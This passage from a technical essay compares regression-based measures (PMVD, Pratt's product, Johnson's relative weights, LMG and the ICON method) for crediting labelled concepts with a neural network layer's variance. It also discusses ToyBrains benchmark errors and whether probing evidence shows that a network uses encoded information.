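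Nobody is likely to know the full causal order of 30 concepts. An auditor who knows part of it, for example that sex precedes income, can average over only the orders consistent with that part.

### PMVD: weights from the data

Feldman's measure, the *proportional marginal variance decomposition* or PMVD, takes the weights from the regression itself. The weight of an order is proportional to

1 / [(R²(all) − R²(first 1)) × (R²(all) − R²(first 2)) × … × (R²(all) − R²(first q − 1))]

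where "first 2" means the first two concepts in that order. Each bracket is the part of R² still to come after those concepts have entered. An order therefore gets a large weight if its early concepts explain nearly everything. In the bystander case, nothing is left for B once A has entered, so the bracket is zero and the order A, B outweighs the order B, A infinitely. Feldman showed that, in the limit, the shares are the same as if the auditor had left out every concept with a zero coefficient. PMVD therefore satisfies exclusion.

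Grömping calculated the weights for the six orderings of three variables with coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. The ordering from largest to smallest coefficient got 83 per cent of the weight, compared with a sixth under LMG. With equal coefficients and the same correlations, the six weights lay between 13 and 21 per cent.

For two concepts, the formula is short:

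share of c₁ = β₁² + 2β₁β₂ρ × β₁² / (β₁² + β₂²)

Each concept keeps its squared coefficient and gets a part of the cross term in proportion to that squared coefficient. This is the same as rescaling the squared coefficients to sum to R², but only with two concepts. In the opposing case, the squared coefficients of 0.64 and 0.23 shrink to shares of 0.30 and 0.11.

PMVD shares also have some of the instability of the coefficients. In the earlier example with two coefficients of 0.2, a correlation of 0.95 and 500 examples, an ordinary sample might give estimates of 0.33 and 0.07. The PMVD shares would then be about 0.15 and 0.007, though the true shares are equal. The LMG shares from the same sample would be 0.084 and 0.074.

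Grömping compared LMG and PMVD in simulations with four variables, drawing 500 samples for each setting. PMVD shares varied clearly more than LMG shares when the correlations were positive, especially if the coefficients were similar. They varied slightly less than LMG shares at moderate negative correlations, and very little for variables with a zero coefficient. PMVD also tends to separate large shares from small ones more clearly, but because its shares vary more, this didn't produce more statistically significant differences in applications. Feldman thought exclusion justified the extra variability. Grömping recommends PMVD only to researchers who consider exclusion indispensable.

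Unequal weights can help to shorten a list of inputs. Clouvel and colleagues applied a generalisation of PMVD to nonlinear models to a computer model of an optical filter, whose 13 inputs correlate at 0.95. A threshold of 5 per cent removed no inputs under the Shapley shares, which ranged from 6 to 11 per cent, but removed seven under the PMVD-style shares, which ranged from 2 to 23 per cent. A substitute model built on the remaining six inputs still predicted 98.79 per cent of the variance, compared with 99.48 per cent for all 13. Their conclusion that the method correctly identified useless inputs seems too strong, because with such high correlations a substitute model that left out a different seven inputs might have done almost as well.

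### Pratt's product of coefficient and correlation

Hoffman's 1960 proposal, which Pratt defended with a set of axioms in 1987, doesn't use orders of entry at all. It scores each concept by its coefficient times its correlation with the unit:

share of concept k = βₖrₖ

The products add up to R² because the explained variance equals the covariance between the unit and its prediction, and the prediction is the sum of the terms βₖcₖ. For two concepts, the share of c₁ is β₁² + β₁β₂ρ, which is its squared coefficient plus half the cross term in R². The LMG share also includes a ρ² term, which can give credit to a concept whose coefficient is zero.

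Pratt's measure works well in three of the test cases. Both bystanders score zero, and the near-duplicates get 0.49 each. But in the opposing case, A gets the full 0.41 and B gets zero despite its real effect, because B's correlation with the unit is zero.

If B's coefficient is −0.3 instead of −0.48, its correlation with the unit is positive (0.18) and its share is −0.05. A's share is then 0.50, which is more than the R² of 0.44. When two positively correlated concepts have coefficients with opposite signs, the weaker concept's share is negative whenever its coefficient is smaller in magnitude than ρ times the stronger one. Grömping reports that even the measure's current advocates treat negative shares as abnormal and want to know their cause before drawing conclusions.

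Averaging over a layer can hide negative shares. If a second unit depends only on B, with a coefficient of 0.23, B's share there is about +0.05. B's score for a layer of these two units is then roughly zero, although both units depend on it. An auditor should therefore count the negative shares before averaging.

Near-copies also produce negative shares by chance. In the example with two coefficients of 0.2, each concept's true share is 0.078, but in about one in eight samples, one concept's estimated coefficient is negative, and so is its share.

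The measure does have two properties that suit layer audits. First, the shares for the columns of a categorical concept add up to the same total whichever category is the reference. This follows from Pratt's axiom that recoding a group of variables should not change the group's importance. Grömping finds the axiom reasonable only at first glance, since recoding also changes how each variable in the group correlates with those outside it. The property is still useful for a concept such as imaging site.

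The other is a low floor. A useless concept has an expected share of about (1 − R²)/n, however strongly it correlates with the other concepts. The drop in R² has practically the same floor.

### Johnson's relative weights

LMG and PMVD both become impractical with long lists of concepts. Johnson's *relative weights* (2000) approximate LMG at very little cost. Fabbris and Genizi had each proposed the same measure earlier, in different forms. The calculation has three steps:

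1. Replace the concepts with the same number of uncorrelated stand-ins, chosen to be as close to the originals as possible.
2. Regress the unit on the stand-ins. Since they are uncorrelated, their squared coefficients add up to R².
3. Divide each squared coefficient among the original concepts, in proportion to their squared correlations with that stand-in.

In symbols, let W be the symmetric square root of P, the matrix of correlations among the concepts. Its entries are the correlations between concepts and stand-ins. Then

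share of concept k = α₁²W₁ₖ² + … + α_q²W_qₖ², where α = W⁻¹r

In the bystander case, each stand-in has a squared correlation of 0.9 with its own concept and 0.1 with the other. The stand-ins' squared coefficients are 0.576 and 0.064. A's share is 0.9 × 0.576 + 0.1 × 0.064 = 0.525, and B's is 0.115. These shares equal the LMG shares, as they always do for two concepts.

With three concepts, the two measures can differ noticeably:

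| Case | Concept | PMVD | Pratt | Johnson | LMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Bystander | B | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Near-duplicate | A and B, each | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Opposing | A | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Opposing | B | 0.11 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Composite bystander | A and B, each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Composite bystander | Z | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

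In the composite case, Johnson's measure ranks both drivers above Z, whereas LMG ranks Z slightly above both. Johnson's measure would rank Z first only if Z's correlations with A and B were above 0.67.

The 2025 presentation *Johnson indices in the context of linear regression with high-dimensional dependent inputs* (Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon) compares the Johnson approximation with LMG in three regressions with ten inputs each. For the inputs it lists, the two methods' shares differ by at most about 0.003, with an R² of around 0.3. Differences this small can still change the order of minor inputs. In one regression, two inputs have LMG shares of 0.011 and 0.010 but Johnson shares of 0.009 and 0.012.

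Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025), in *Variance-based importance measures for high-dimensional linear model via Johnson indices*, applied Johnson indices to house prices in Ames, Iowa. The dataset has 79 features, too many for LMG or PMVD. They computed the indices for the 34 numerical features, picked the ten most influential, and calculated the slower measures only for those. An auditor could shorten a list of concepts in the same way, but any driver outside the top ten would be missing from the regression, and credit for the variance it explains would go to the concepts correlated with it.

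Nobody seems to have a general bound on the gap between Johnson's shares and LMG. Clouvel and colleagues list measuring this gap as future work. In 2014, Thomas and colleagues called Johnson's method theoretically flawed and recommended that researchers stop using it. Grömping thinks this is too harsh. She prefers LMG where it is feasible and recommends Johnson's measure as a substitute where it isn't.

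Like LMG, Johnson's measure tends to give near-copies similar shares, a property Clouvel and colleagues call "grouping". They point out that grouping conflicts with exclusion when one of two near-copies has a zero coefficient, because grouping requires the two shares to be nearly equal and exclusion requires that copy's share to be zero. They suggest exclusion for studying direct influence and grouping when the correlations themselves carry important information. On the Swiss fertility data, education's share of the explained variance is 46 per cent under LMG and 48 per cent under Johnson's measure, but 59 per cent under Pratt's and 64 per cent under PMVD.

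### How ICON works

ICON (Independent Canonical Concept), the method of Rane and colleagues, again uses a single order of entry but determines that order from the data. It uses *partial least squares* (PLS), a technique for finding linear associations between two large, internally correlated sets of variables. Here the two sets are the standardised layer activations H and the matrix C′, which contains the concepts and the outcome.

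**Finding a pair of directions.** PLS looks for a weighted sum of units, t = Hu, and a weighted sum of concepts, s = C′v, with the largest possible covariance:

maximise Cov(Hu, C′v), where u and v both have length 1

The sum t is a pattern of activity across the layer, and s is the corresponding mixture of concepts. PLS then removes the part of each unit that t predicts and the part of each concept that s predicts, and searches what remains for the next pair. Each new t is therefore uncorrelated with earlier t's, and each new s with earlier s's. The search stops when a new pair would account for less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance between units and concepts.

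**Measuring what each pair explains.** Let γ be the column of slopes from regressing each unit on t. The pattern t then accounts for a variance of ‖γ‖²Var(t) in the layer, where ‖γ‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. Only part of this comes from the concepts, so ICON regresses t on all the original concepts together and multiplies by the resulting R²:

share of the pair = ‖γ‖² × Var(t) × R²(t) / Var(H)

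Var(H) is the total variance of the layer, which equals the number of units after standardisation.

**Dividing each share among the concepts.** ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v and enters them in that order into a regression that predicts t. Each concept gets its sequential share:

score of concept k = sum over pairs of ‖γ‖² × (variance of t that k adds) / Var(H)

The concept with the largest weight is therefore credited with all the variance it shares with the other concepts. Rane and colleagues call this a convention, which they chose to reduce false positives in screening. The weights only set the order of entry, because they describe how PLS built the mixture s, not how much of t each concept explains.

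The unexplained remainder consists of the part of each t that the concepts don't predict and the part of the layer outside all the patterns. The concept scores, the outcome's score and the remainder sum to one.

### ICON on a single unit

If the layer has only one unit h, there is nothing to combine on the activation side, so t is simply h. With all variables standardised, the covariance that PLS maximises is

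Cov(h, C′v) = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + …

where rₖ is concept k's correlation with the unit. For weights of length 1, this is largest when v is proportional to r. The squared weights are then proportional to rₖ², the marginal R² of each concept. Removing t from the layer leaves nothing, so there is only one pair. Its slope is 1, and its share is the R² of the full model.

On one unit, ICON is therefore a sequential regression in which concepts enter in order of marginal R². This applies directly to some real layers. For example, the network that predicts age from brain scans outputs a single number, so its last layer has one unit. The rule gives these scores on the test cases:

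| Case | Order of entry | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A, B | A 0.64, B 0 |
| Near-duplicate | A and B tie | 0.95 for whichever enters first, 0.02 for the other |
| Opposing | A, B | A 0.26, B 0.15 |
| Composite bystander | Z, then A and B tie | Z 0.36, then 0.03 and 0.11 |

ICON assigns no importance to an ordinary bystander. A single driver has a higher marginal R² than its bystander, so the driver enters first, and the bystander then explains no additional variance. In the opposing case, ICON also detects B, which Pratt's measure misses.

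The near-duplicate result is much less satisfactory. If the coefficients were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of equal, the scores would still be 0.95 and 0.02. In noisier units, the weaker concept often enters first and takes nearly all the credit. This happens in about a third of samples when the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.15, the correlation is 0.95 and there are 500 examples. Grömping warned in 2007 that using a selection procedure to set the order can produce "quite arbitrary allocations", as it does here.

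Rane and colleagues note that an auditor can inspect the squared weights to see which concepts share variance. Near-duplicates would have almost equal weights, which is a useful warning. But two uncorrelated concepts with equal effects would also have equal weights, so the auditor needs to check the correlation between the concepts too.

ICON does worst on the composite bystander. Z has the highest correlation with the unit, so it enters first and takes 0.36 of the 0.50 that the regression explains. A bystander is sure to score zero only if every driver enters before it. In the earlier example with four uncorrelated drivers, a fifth concept that correlated with each of them at just over 0.25 would enter first and score 0.16, compared with 0.06 under LMG. ICON was the most accurate measure on hidden layers in simulations by Rane and colleagues, but they built each correlated bystander to follow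 just one driver, so no labelled concept was like Z.

The outcome itself can act as Z. Suppose a skin-cancer network's output depends only on two artefacts that both correlate with the diagnosis. The diagnosis may then correlate with the output more strongly than either artefact does. ICON would enter the diagnosis first and give it most of the credit, and an auditor could take this as evidence that the network had learned something real about the disease. Including the outcome column protects against false alarms, but it can also hide the network's reliance on a combination of shortcuts.

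Backward elimination would avoid the problem with Z. The auditor removes the concept with the smallest drop in R², recomputes the drops, removes the next, and then enters the concepts in the reverse order. Z is removed first, so it enters last and scores zero, while A and B get 0.25 each. Grömping notes that an order chosen this way guarantees exclusion. Backward elimination doesn't help with near-duplicates, where one concept would still get 0.95 and the other 0.02.

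### Wider layers

These one-unit results don't fully show how ICON behaves on a wide layer. For the first pair, the weights in v are proportional to the concepts' correlations with t at any layer width, so concepts enter in that order. But the scores also depend on which patterns PLS finds and on what it assigns to later pairs.

Suppose a layer has many units with independent noise. Half of them depend only on A and half only on B, each with a coefficient of 0.7. Z again correlates at 0.6 with both, and A and B are uncorrelated. The first pattern is the sum of A and B, and Z still enters first. The second pattern is the difference between A and B, and Z contributes nothing to it. Over both pairs, Z and one driver each score 0.18, and the other driver scores 0.14. Z's share of the explained variance has fallen from 72 to 36 per cent because A and B now drive different units.

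The explained total can also differ from the layer's R². For example, a layer might have two units, one that correlates with the ruler label at 0.5 and one that doesn't correlate with it at all. The units correlate with each other at 0.8, perhaps because both respond to something unlabelled. The ruler label explains 25 per cent of the variance in the first unit and none in the second, so the layer's R² is 0.125.

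If the ruler is the only variable in C′, the pattern t consists of the first unit alone. This pattern accounts for all the variance of the first unit and 64 per cent of the variance of the second. ICON's equations assign the ruler a quarter of each amount, or 25 and 16 per cent, which gives a layer score of 0.205. The score and the remainder still sum to one, but the ruler's score includes variance from a unit that is uncorrelated with the ruler. With a single concept, this effect can only raise the score above R². It would be easy to measure the effect in trained layers by comparing ICON's explained total with the R² of the full model on examples that neither calculation used for fitting.

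The stopping rule can have the opposite effect, reducing a concept's small share to zero. Suppose 999 units each correlate with A at 0.5, and one more unit is an exact copy of B, which is unrelated to A. The pair for B accounts for 0.4 per cent of the total squared covariance, so ICON stops before reaching it and B scores zero. B's true share of the layer is only 0.1 per cent, so this hardly affects the accuracy of the decomposition. But an auditor who took the zero to mean that the layer contains no information about B would be wrong, because a linear probe could read B from that one unit without error.

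## How the measures fared against known ground truth

In a real network, nobody knows how much of a layer's variance each concept causes, so the scores can't be checked against a correct answer. Rane and colleagues therefore ran the measures on networks trained with ToyBrains, a simulator that Rane and others released in 2024. ToyBrains users choose which variables cause which, and can work out the correct answer from those choices.

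### The simulated images

ToyBrains generates colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Sixteen attributes control the position, colour and intensity of the shapes in each image. One of them carries the true signal, meaning that it also affects the yes-or-no outcome the network learns to predict. The auditor has no label for this attribute. Each of the other fifteen depends on a different concept from a labelled pool of 100:

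| Role of the concept | Number | Affects the image | Affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Image only | 13 | Yes | No |
| Outcome only | 3 | No | Yes |
| Bystander | 60 | No | No |
| Independent | 22 | No | No |

Each bystander correlates with one of the 15 concepts that affect the image. The correlation is 0.2 for twenty bystanders, 0.4 for another twenty and 0.6 for another twenty.

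The researchers made six versions of this setup by varying how strongly the true signal and the two confounders influence the outcome. For each version they trained 15 networks on 5,000 images, using five layer widths and three random starts, for 90 networks in all. Every network had convolutional layers followed by two ordinary hidden layers and a single output unit. Their balanced accuracy (the average over the two outcome classes) was about 76 per cent. Each audit used 500 new images and 30 of the 100 concepts, plus the outcome.

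### What counts as the correct answer

Bystanders also correlate with the layer, so the researchers determined each variable's true importance by intervening in the simulator rather than by measuring correlation. A variable's true importance is the share of the layer's variance that appears when the researchers set that variable to different values. Changing a bystander doesn't change the image, so every bystander's true importance is zero. For a linear unit whose causes don't influence one another, the variance an intervention produces is the squared standardised coefficient.

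The true shares differ greatly between layers. The table gives medians for two of the six versions, in per cent of the total true importance:

| Version | Layer | True signal | Confounder 1 | Confounder 2 | Image-only concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal has no influence on the outcome | Second-to-last hidden | 1 | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| | Last hidden | 1 | 35 | 18 | 46 |
| | Output | 0 | 77 | 21 | 2 |
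| Signal has the strongest influence | Second-to-last hidden | 20 | 0 | 7 | 72 |
| | Last hidden | 47 | 0 | 16 | 37 |
| | Output | 73 | 0 | 26 | 1 |

The networks gradually discard information that doesn't help predict the outcome. The 13 image-only concepts account for most of the importance in the second-to-last hidden layer but almost none at the output. The strength of a confounder's link to the outcome doesn't reliably indicate its true share of the importance. In the first version, confounder 1 is more weakly linked to the outcome than confounder 2 but has more than three times its importance at the output. A confounder's share also depends on how it affects the image and how many values it can take, so the researchers measured the true shares in each trained network.

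### Errors on the 90 networks

After rescaling each method's scores to sum to 1, Rane and colleagues measured the *total variation distance* between the estimated and the true shares:

error = ½ × (sum over all variables of |estimated share − true share|)

The error is 0 if every share is right and 1 if all the credit goes to variables that should get none. In the bystander case, A should get all the credit. LMG gives B 18 per cent of the explained variance, so its error would be 0.18. Marginal R² gives B 26 per cent of the total score, for an error of 0.26.

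The median errors over the 90 networks were as follows:

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden | 0.33 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Last hidden | 0.23 | 0.38 (drop in R²) |
| Output unit | 0.16 | 0.14 (drop in R²) |

ICON was clearly the most accurate method in both hidden layers, while the drop in R² was slightly more accurate than the other methods at the output. Linear probes had an error of 0.69 in the second-to-last hidden layer. The comparison also included two versions of concept activation vectors, a method that finds a direction in the layer for each concept and measures how consistently the output changes when activations move in that direction. One version, CAV-signal, did worse than the probes, with an error of 0.75.

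ICON's error of 0.23 means that it assigned nearly a quarter of the credit to the wrong variables. Rane and colleagues attribute most of this error to the lack of a label for the true signal, which forces every method to use the outcome as a stand-in.

Shapley shares were among the methods tested, but their errors appear only in charts, without numerical values. Based on the results for the best other methods, the Shapley error must have been at least 0.52 in the second-to-last hidden layer and 0.38 in the last one.

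### Where the credit went wrong

In the last hidden layer, concepts with a true importance of zero contributed 0.06 to ICON's error, 0.16 to the drop's and 0.36 to CAV-signal's. The error formula halves each discrepancy, so the three measures assigned these concepts about 12, 32 and 72 per cent of the total importance. ICON's total error was 0.15 lower than the drop's, and these concepts account for 0.10 of that difference.

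All three measures gave more credit to useless concepts that correlate with a concept that matters. At a correlation of 0.6, these bystanders got 7 to 17 times as much credit as independent useless concepts under marginal R², 7 to 12 times as much with linear probes, and only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much with ICON.

These ratios depend partly on the size of the auditing dataset. With 500 examples, an independent concept has a marginal R² of about 0.002 from chance alone. With 5,000 examples, it would be about 0.0002, while the credit a bystander gets through correlation would stay the same. The ratio for marginal R² would then be well over 50, even though the measure would be more precise.

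Squared coefficients and the drop in R² showed no such rise with correlation, but they gave even independent concepts at least three times as much credit as ICON did. The floor under both scores would produce this excess. With 500 examples, the drops of twenty useless concepts can add up to almost 4 per cent of the layer's variance. If the drops of the real concepts add up to 8 per cent, the useless ones get about 31 per cent of the credit after rescaling, close to the 32 per cent in the experiment.

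The floor might also explain why the drop did best at the output, where concepts usually explain more of the variance. In the skin-cancer network, for example, the unexplained share fell from about 80 per cent in the hidden layers to about 55 per cent at the output. The real concepts then have larger drops, so the same amount of chance credit matters less.

Rane and colleagues did not test the drop in adjusted R², which removes the floor on average. ICON's lead over that measure would probably be much smaller.

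### More concepts, fewer examples

In a second set of runs, the researchers kept the number of examples at 500 and varied the number of concepts from 5 to 100. ICON's error stayed at about 0.3 or below in every layer. Every other method's error rose, reaching 0.72 for linear probes and 0.85 for CAV-signal in the last hidden layer. Other methods matched ICON only when there were few concepts, up to 5 for Shapley shares and up to 10 for the drop.

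Based on this result, Rane and colleagues advise auditors to supply as many labelled concepts as they have. The advice seems sound when most of the extra concepts are irrelevant, as they were in ToyBrains. It is less certain when the list includes several versions of a concept that matters, because no two of the concepts that affected the image in ToyBrains measured the same thing.

The next experiment kept the number of concepts at 30 and varied the number of examples from 25 to 5,000. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 examples. The drop measure needed about 5,000 to reach the same accuracy in the last hidden layer. Linear probes barely improved over the whole range, so sampling error can't have been the main source of their error.

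With 25 examples, the full model isn't usable. A regression with 30 concepts and the outcome can fit 25 examples perfectly, even without one of the concepts, so every drop in fit is zero. Partial least squares avoids this problem because it never solves for all the coefficients at once. This is an advantage of ICON for an auditor with a few hundred labelled examples.

Layer width made little difference. ICON was the most accurate method at every width tested, from 128 to 2,048 units in the last hidden layer and from 512 to 8,192 in the layer before it.

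### Cases the benchmark left out

The 15 concepts that affect the image are independent of one another, so the ToyBrains tests included no pair of correlated concepts that both affect the image. Such pairs are common in real data. In the UK Biobank data, for example, scan date and table position are correlated, and both could plausibly affect the image.

A small calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose a unit is h = 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.3C + noise, where A and B are correlated but neither influences the other, and C is independent of both. Intervening on each concept produces variances of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.09, so the true shares are 39, 39 and 22 per cent. The last two columns of the next table give each measure's error on this unit at two levels of correlation, without sampling error. The first two use the bystander case, h = 0.8A + noise, with two causal directions.

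| Measure | A influences B | B influences A | A and B both matter, correlation 0.5 | A and B both matter, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 0.26 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Squared coefficient | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in R² | 0 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| LMG share | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ICON | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The ToyBrains bystanders all belong to the first column, where ICON, the drop and the squared coefficient are exactly right and can differ only because of sampling error.

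The drop fails badly when A and B correlate at 0.95. Each looks dispensable, so C gets 74 per cent of the credit instead of 22. ICON does almost as badly because it gives 85 per cent to whichever of the two enters first. At a correlation of 0.5, the drop is nearly right, while ICON still has an error of 0.24. The drop could therefore do better than ICON on a benchmark with moderately correlated causes, at least if the auditing dataset is large. However, the calculation covers only a single unit. On a wide layer where some units depend mainly on A and others mainly on B, ICON would probably divide the credit more evenly.

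Squared coefficients have no error in these two columns because the score and the true importance of a linear unit's separate causes have the same definition. With real data, the squared coefficients' sampling error would be largest where A and B are nearly identical.

The second column concerns the rule that bystanders should get no credit. That rule is correct in ToyBrains, because ToyBrains generates bystanders from the concepts they follow and changing them would not change the image. But the rule puts LMG at a disadvantage, because LMG always gives a correlated bystander some of the credit. If B influences A instead, as in Grömping's objection to exclusion, intervening on B does change the unit. Marginal R² is then exactly right, LMG has a small error, and the three measures that give B no credit have the largest errors. The data are the same in both columns, so no measure could do well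 in both.

An auditor should therefore ask which column the concepts probably belong to. Scanner settings and image artefacts seldom influence other concepts on the list through the patient's body, so ToyBrains is a reasonable guide for them. Age and sex influence many of the health and social variables in UK Biobank, and ToyBrains provides little evidence about concepts like these.

It also matters that the researchers who proposed ICON chose the benchmark, the competing methods and the scoring. That is normal for a paper introducing a method, and they reported the layer where ICON lost. But the 90 networks all come from one causal graph and one basic architecture, so they provide less independent evidence than 90 unrelated networks would. The researchers have published their code and the settings for regenerating the images, so another group could add links between the image-affecting concepts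 and rerun the comparison with fairly little work. I expect this would change the ranking of methods.

### How much the estimates vary from sample to sample

Simulations outside neural networks cover some of the cases that ToyBrains omits. One example is Grömping's comparison of LMG with PMVD on four variables, which used these settings:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Correlations, same for every pair | −0.3 to 0.9 |
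| Correlations, weaker between more distant variables | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| Distribution of the variables | Normal or exponential |
| Coefficients | Seven sets, from all equal to very unequal |
| Examples | 100 or 1,000 |
| R² | 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9 |

Unlike ToyBrains, her simulations included many correlated variables that all had real effects. She compared each measure's estimates with the value that the same measure would give with unlimited data, rather than scoring both measures against a common correct answer. This tests how precise each measure is, but not whether it captures the right quantity.

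Both measures came closer to their own true values as the sample size or R² grew. PMVD shares were less stable than LMG shares under positive correlation, and they sometimes also varied a lot when the correlation was strongly negative. In most settings, LMG shares varied most from sample to sample when the correlations were weak. They are steadier under strong correlation because they become closer to equal whatever the coefficients are, so a stable LMG share is weak evidence that a concept has its own effect.

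PMVD's advantage for variables with a coefficient of zero was clearest when R² was high. Grömping still preferred LMG in terms of variability, because PMVD's advantages were typically much smaller than its disadvantages.

Her hardest setting had 100 examples, or 25 per variable, and an R² of 0.25. The standard ToyBrains audit had only about 16 examples per variable, and hidden layers often have a lower R². Layer audits could therefore be noisier than anything in her study, although averaging over many units will remove some of the noise.

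### Recovering importance in tables of data

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated ordinary tables of data with 10 or 50 variables and 200 or 1,000 examples. Forty per cent of the variables came in pairs with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. In half of the pairs, both members affected the outcome equally, through their average. In the other half, one member affected the outcome and the other was a proxy, or bystander. The remaining variables were irrelevant and independent. With four kinds of relationship between variables and outcome, this made 48 scenarios, which they ran 50 times each.

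True importance was computed in three ways for every variable. Marginal importance corresponds to marginal R², Shapley importance to the LMG share, and conditional importance to the drop in R², except that all three also count nonlinear effects. For a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.9, the formulas for true importance give the values below, with the squared coefficients added for comparison. The effect of a variable with a proxy is set to 1.

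| Variable | Marginal | Drop | Shapley | Squared coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a real effect and a proxy | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.595 | 1.00 |
| Its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Each member of a pair that acts together | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.25 |

If these values were scored as in ToyBrains, marginal importance would have an error of 0.39 and Shapley importance 0.36, even with unlimited data. The drop would have no error, although the design includes strongly correlated causes. Every variable with an effect has exactly one correlated partner, and all the correlations are equal, so the drop shrinks every score by the same factor, which rescaling removes. The drop is inaccurate when some concepts have near-copies on the list and others don't, as in the calculation with A, B and C.

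Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared each kind of estimate with its own true value, as Grömping had done, instead of scoring the measures in this way, because they mainly wanted to know which prediction method recovers importance best. They tested two *tabular foundation models* (pretrained networks that predict from a table of labelled examples without further training), three methods based on decision trees, and the elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Of these, the elastic net is the closest to the regressions in a layer audit.

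For linear relationships, the rank correlations between estimated and true importance were as follows, where 1 would mean an entirely correct order.

| Prediction method | Marginal | Drop | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
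| CatBoost (trees) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Elastic net | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Every method recovered the order of the drops best, but the three orders are not equally hard to recover, so this doesn't make the drop a better measure. At a correlation of 0.9, the marginal values of the variables with effects and their proxies lie between 0.81 and 1.00, so small errors can swap them. The drops are much further apart in relative terms. The Shapley results come only from the tables with 10 variables, where just four variables are ranked and a single swap has a large effect.

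For linear relationships, all six prediction methods had nearly the same error in the sizes of the Shapley shares, between 0.044 and 0.047, although their predictions differed considerably in accuracy. Most of that error therefore probably came from approximating the Shapley values with 128 examples and a random sample of orders. The same could be true of the Shapley scores in the larger ToyBrains audits.

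Linear regression did much worse when the relationships were not linear. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used each method to pick out the variables with a positive drop, given the number of such variables. With linear relationships, 99.5 per cent of the elastic net's picks were correct. This fell to 52 per cent for a mixture of curved relationships, compared with about 90 per cent for the other methods. When the outcome depended only on products of two variables, it fell to 37 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for random picks.

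All the regression-based measures of a layer share this weakness, however they divide the explained variance. For example, a unit that is most active for middle-aged patients could show almost no linear association with age. The weakness is less serious for yes-or-no concepts, because a straight line can always pass through the two averages. But the measures can still miss a yes-or-no concept if its effect depends on another concept. If a unit is active when a photograph has either a ruler or a plaster but not both, and each is present in half the photographs independently of the other, both concepts will score zero on every measure.

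## Whether a high score means the network uses the concept

An auditor who finds that rulers explain 10 per cent of a layer's variance usually wants to know whether rulers affect the diagnosis. There are three different claims here:

- The concept explains variance in the layer, meaning that its label helps to predict the activations.
- The layer depends on the concept, meaning that changing the concept in the input would change the activations.
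- The prediction depends on the concept, meaning that changing it would change the network's output.

A regression directly supports only the claim that a concept explains variance in a layer. A correlated concept can explain variance in a layer that doesn't depend on it. A layer can also depend on a concept that has no effect on the prediction, even if later layers use every unit. Suppose a layer has two units, (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, where A and B are uncorrelated, and the network's output is the sum of the two units. Each concept explains half of the layer's variance on all four measures, and changing B would change both units. But B cancels out of the sum, so the output depends only on A.

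Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe the same possibility for race and disease in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Two tasks can share all their features and still be unrelated, because each weights the features differently. Glocker and colleagues consider such a disease model potentially safe, even though someone could predict a patient's race from its features.

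A low score can also mislead, because the output may depend only on the one unit in a hundred that encodes the concept. Scoring concepts against the output instead of the layer measures their relation to the prediction directly and takes little computation. But a concept the network doesn't use can still score high if it correlates with one the network does use, because it can then explain variance in the output just as it does in a hidden layer.

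### Evidence that encoded information can go unused

Most of the evidence comes from probes rather than regressions of the layer on concepts, but it is relevant to both because neither method measures what later layers do with the activations.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs with past-tense main verbs, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still predict the tense of new sentences from these networks' representations. For one architecture, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing.

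Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. Without them, the two figures fell to about 63 and 64 per cent, still above chance. In a simpler experiment, the researchers inserted the letter c into half of their training strings at random. The networks encoded whether a string contained a c, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks encoded it less.

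These experiments show that a network can encode a property that wasn't useful for its training task, but they don't quite show that the property has no effect on the output. A network trained only on past-tense sentences hasn't been trained to give the same output for other tenses, so its output might still change with the tense.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a network uses a property. They deleted information about the property from BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. To delete the information, they trained a linear classifier to read the property from the last layer, removed the direction the classifier used, and repeated both steps until no linear classifier did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction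 accuracy was 94 per cent before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 94 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

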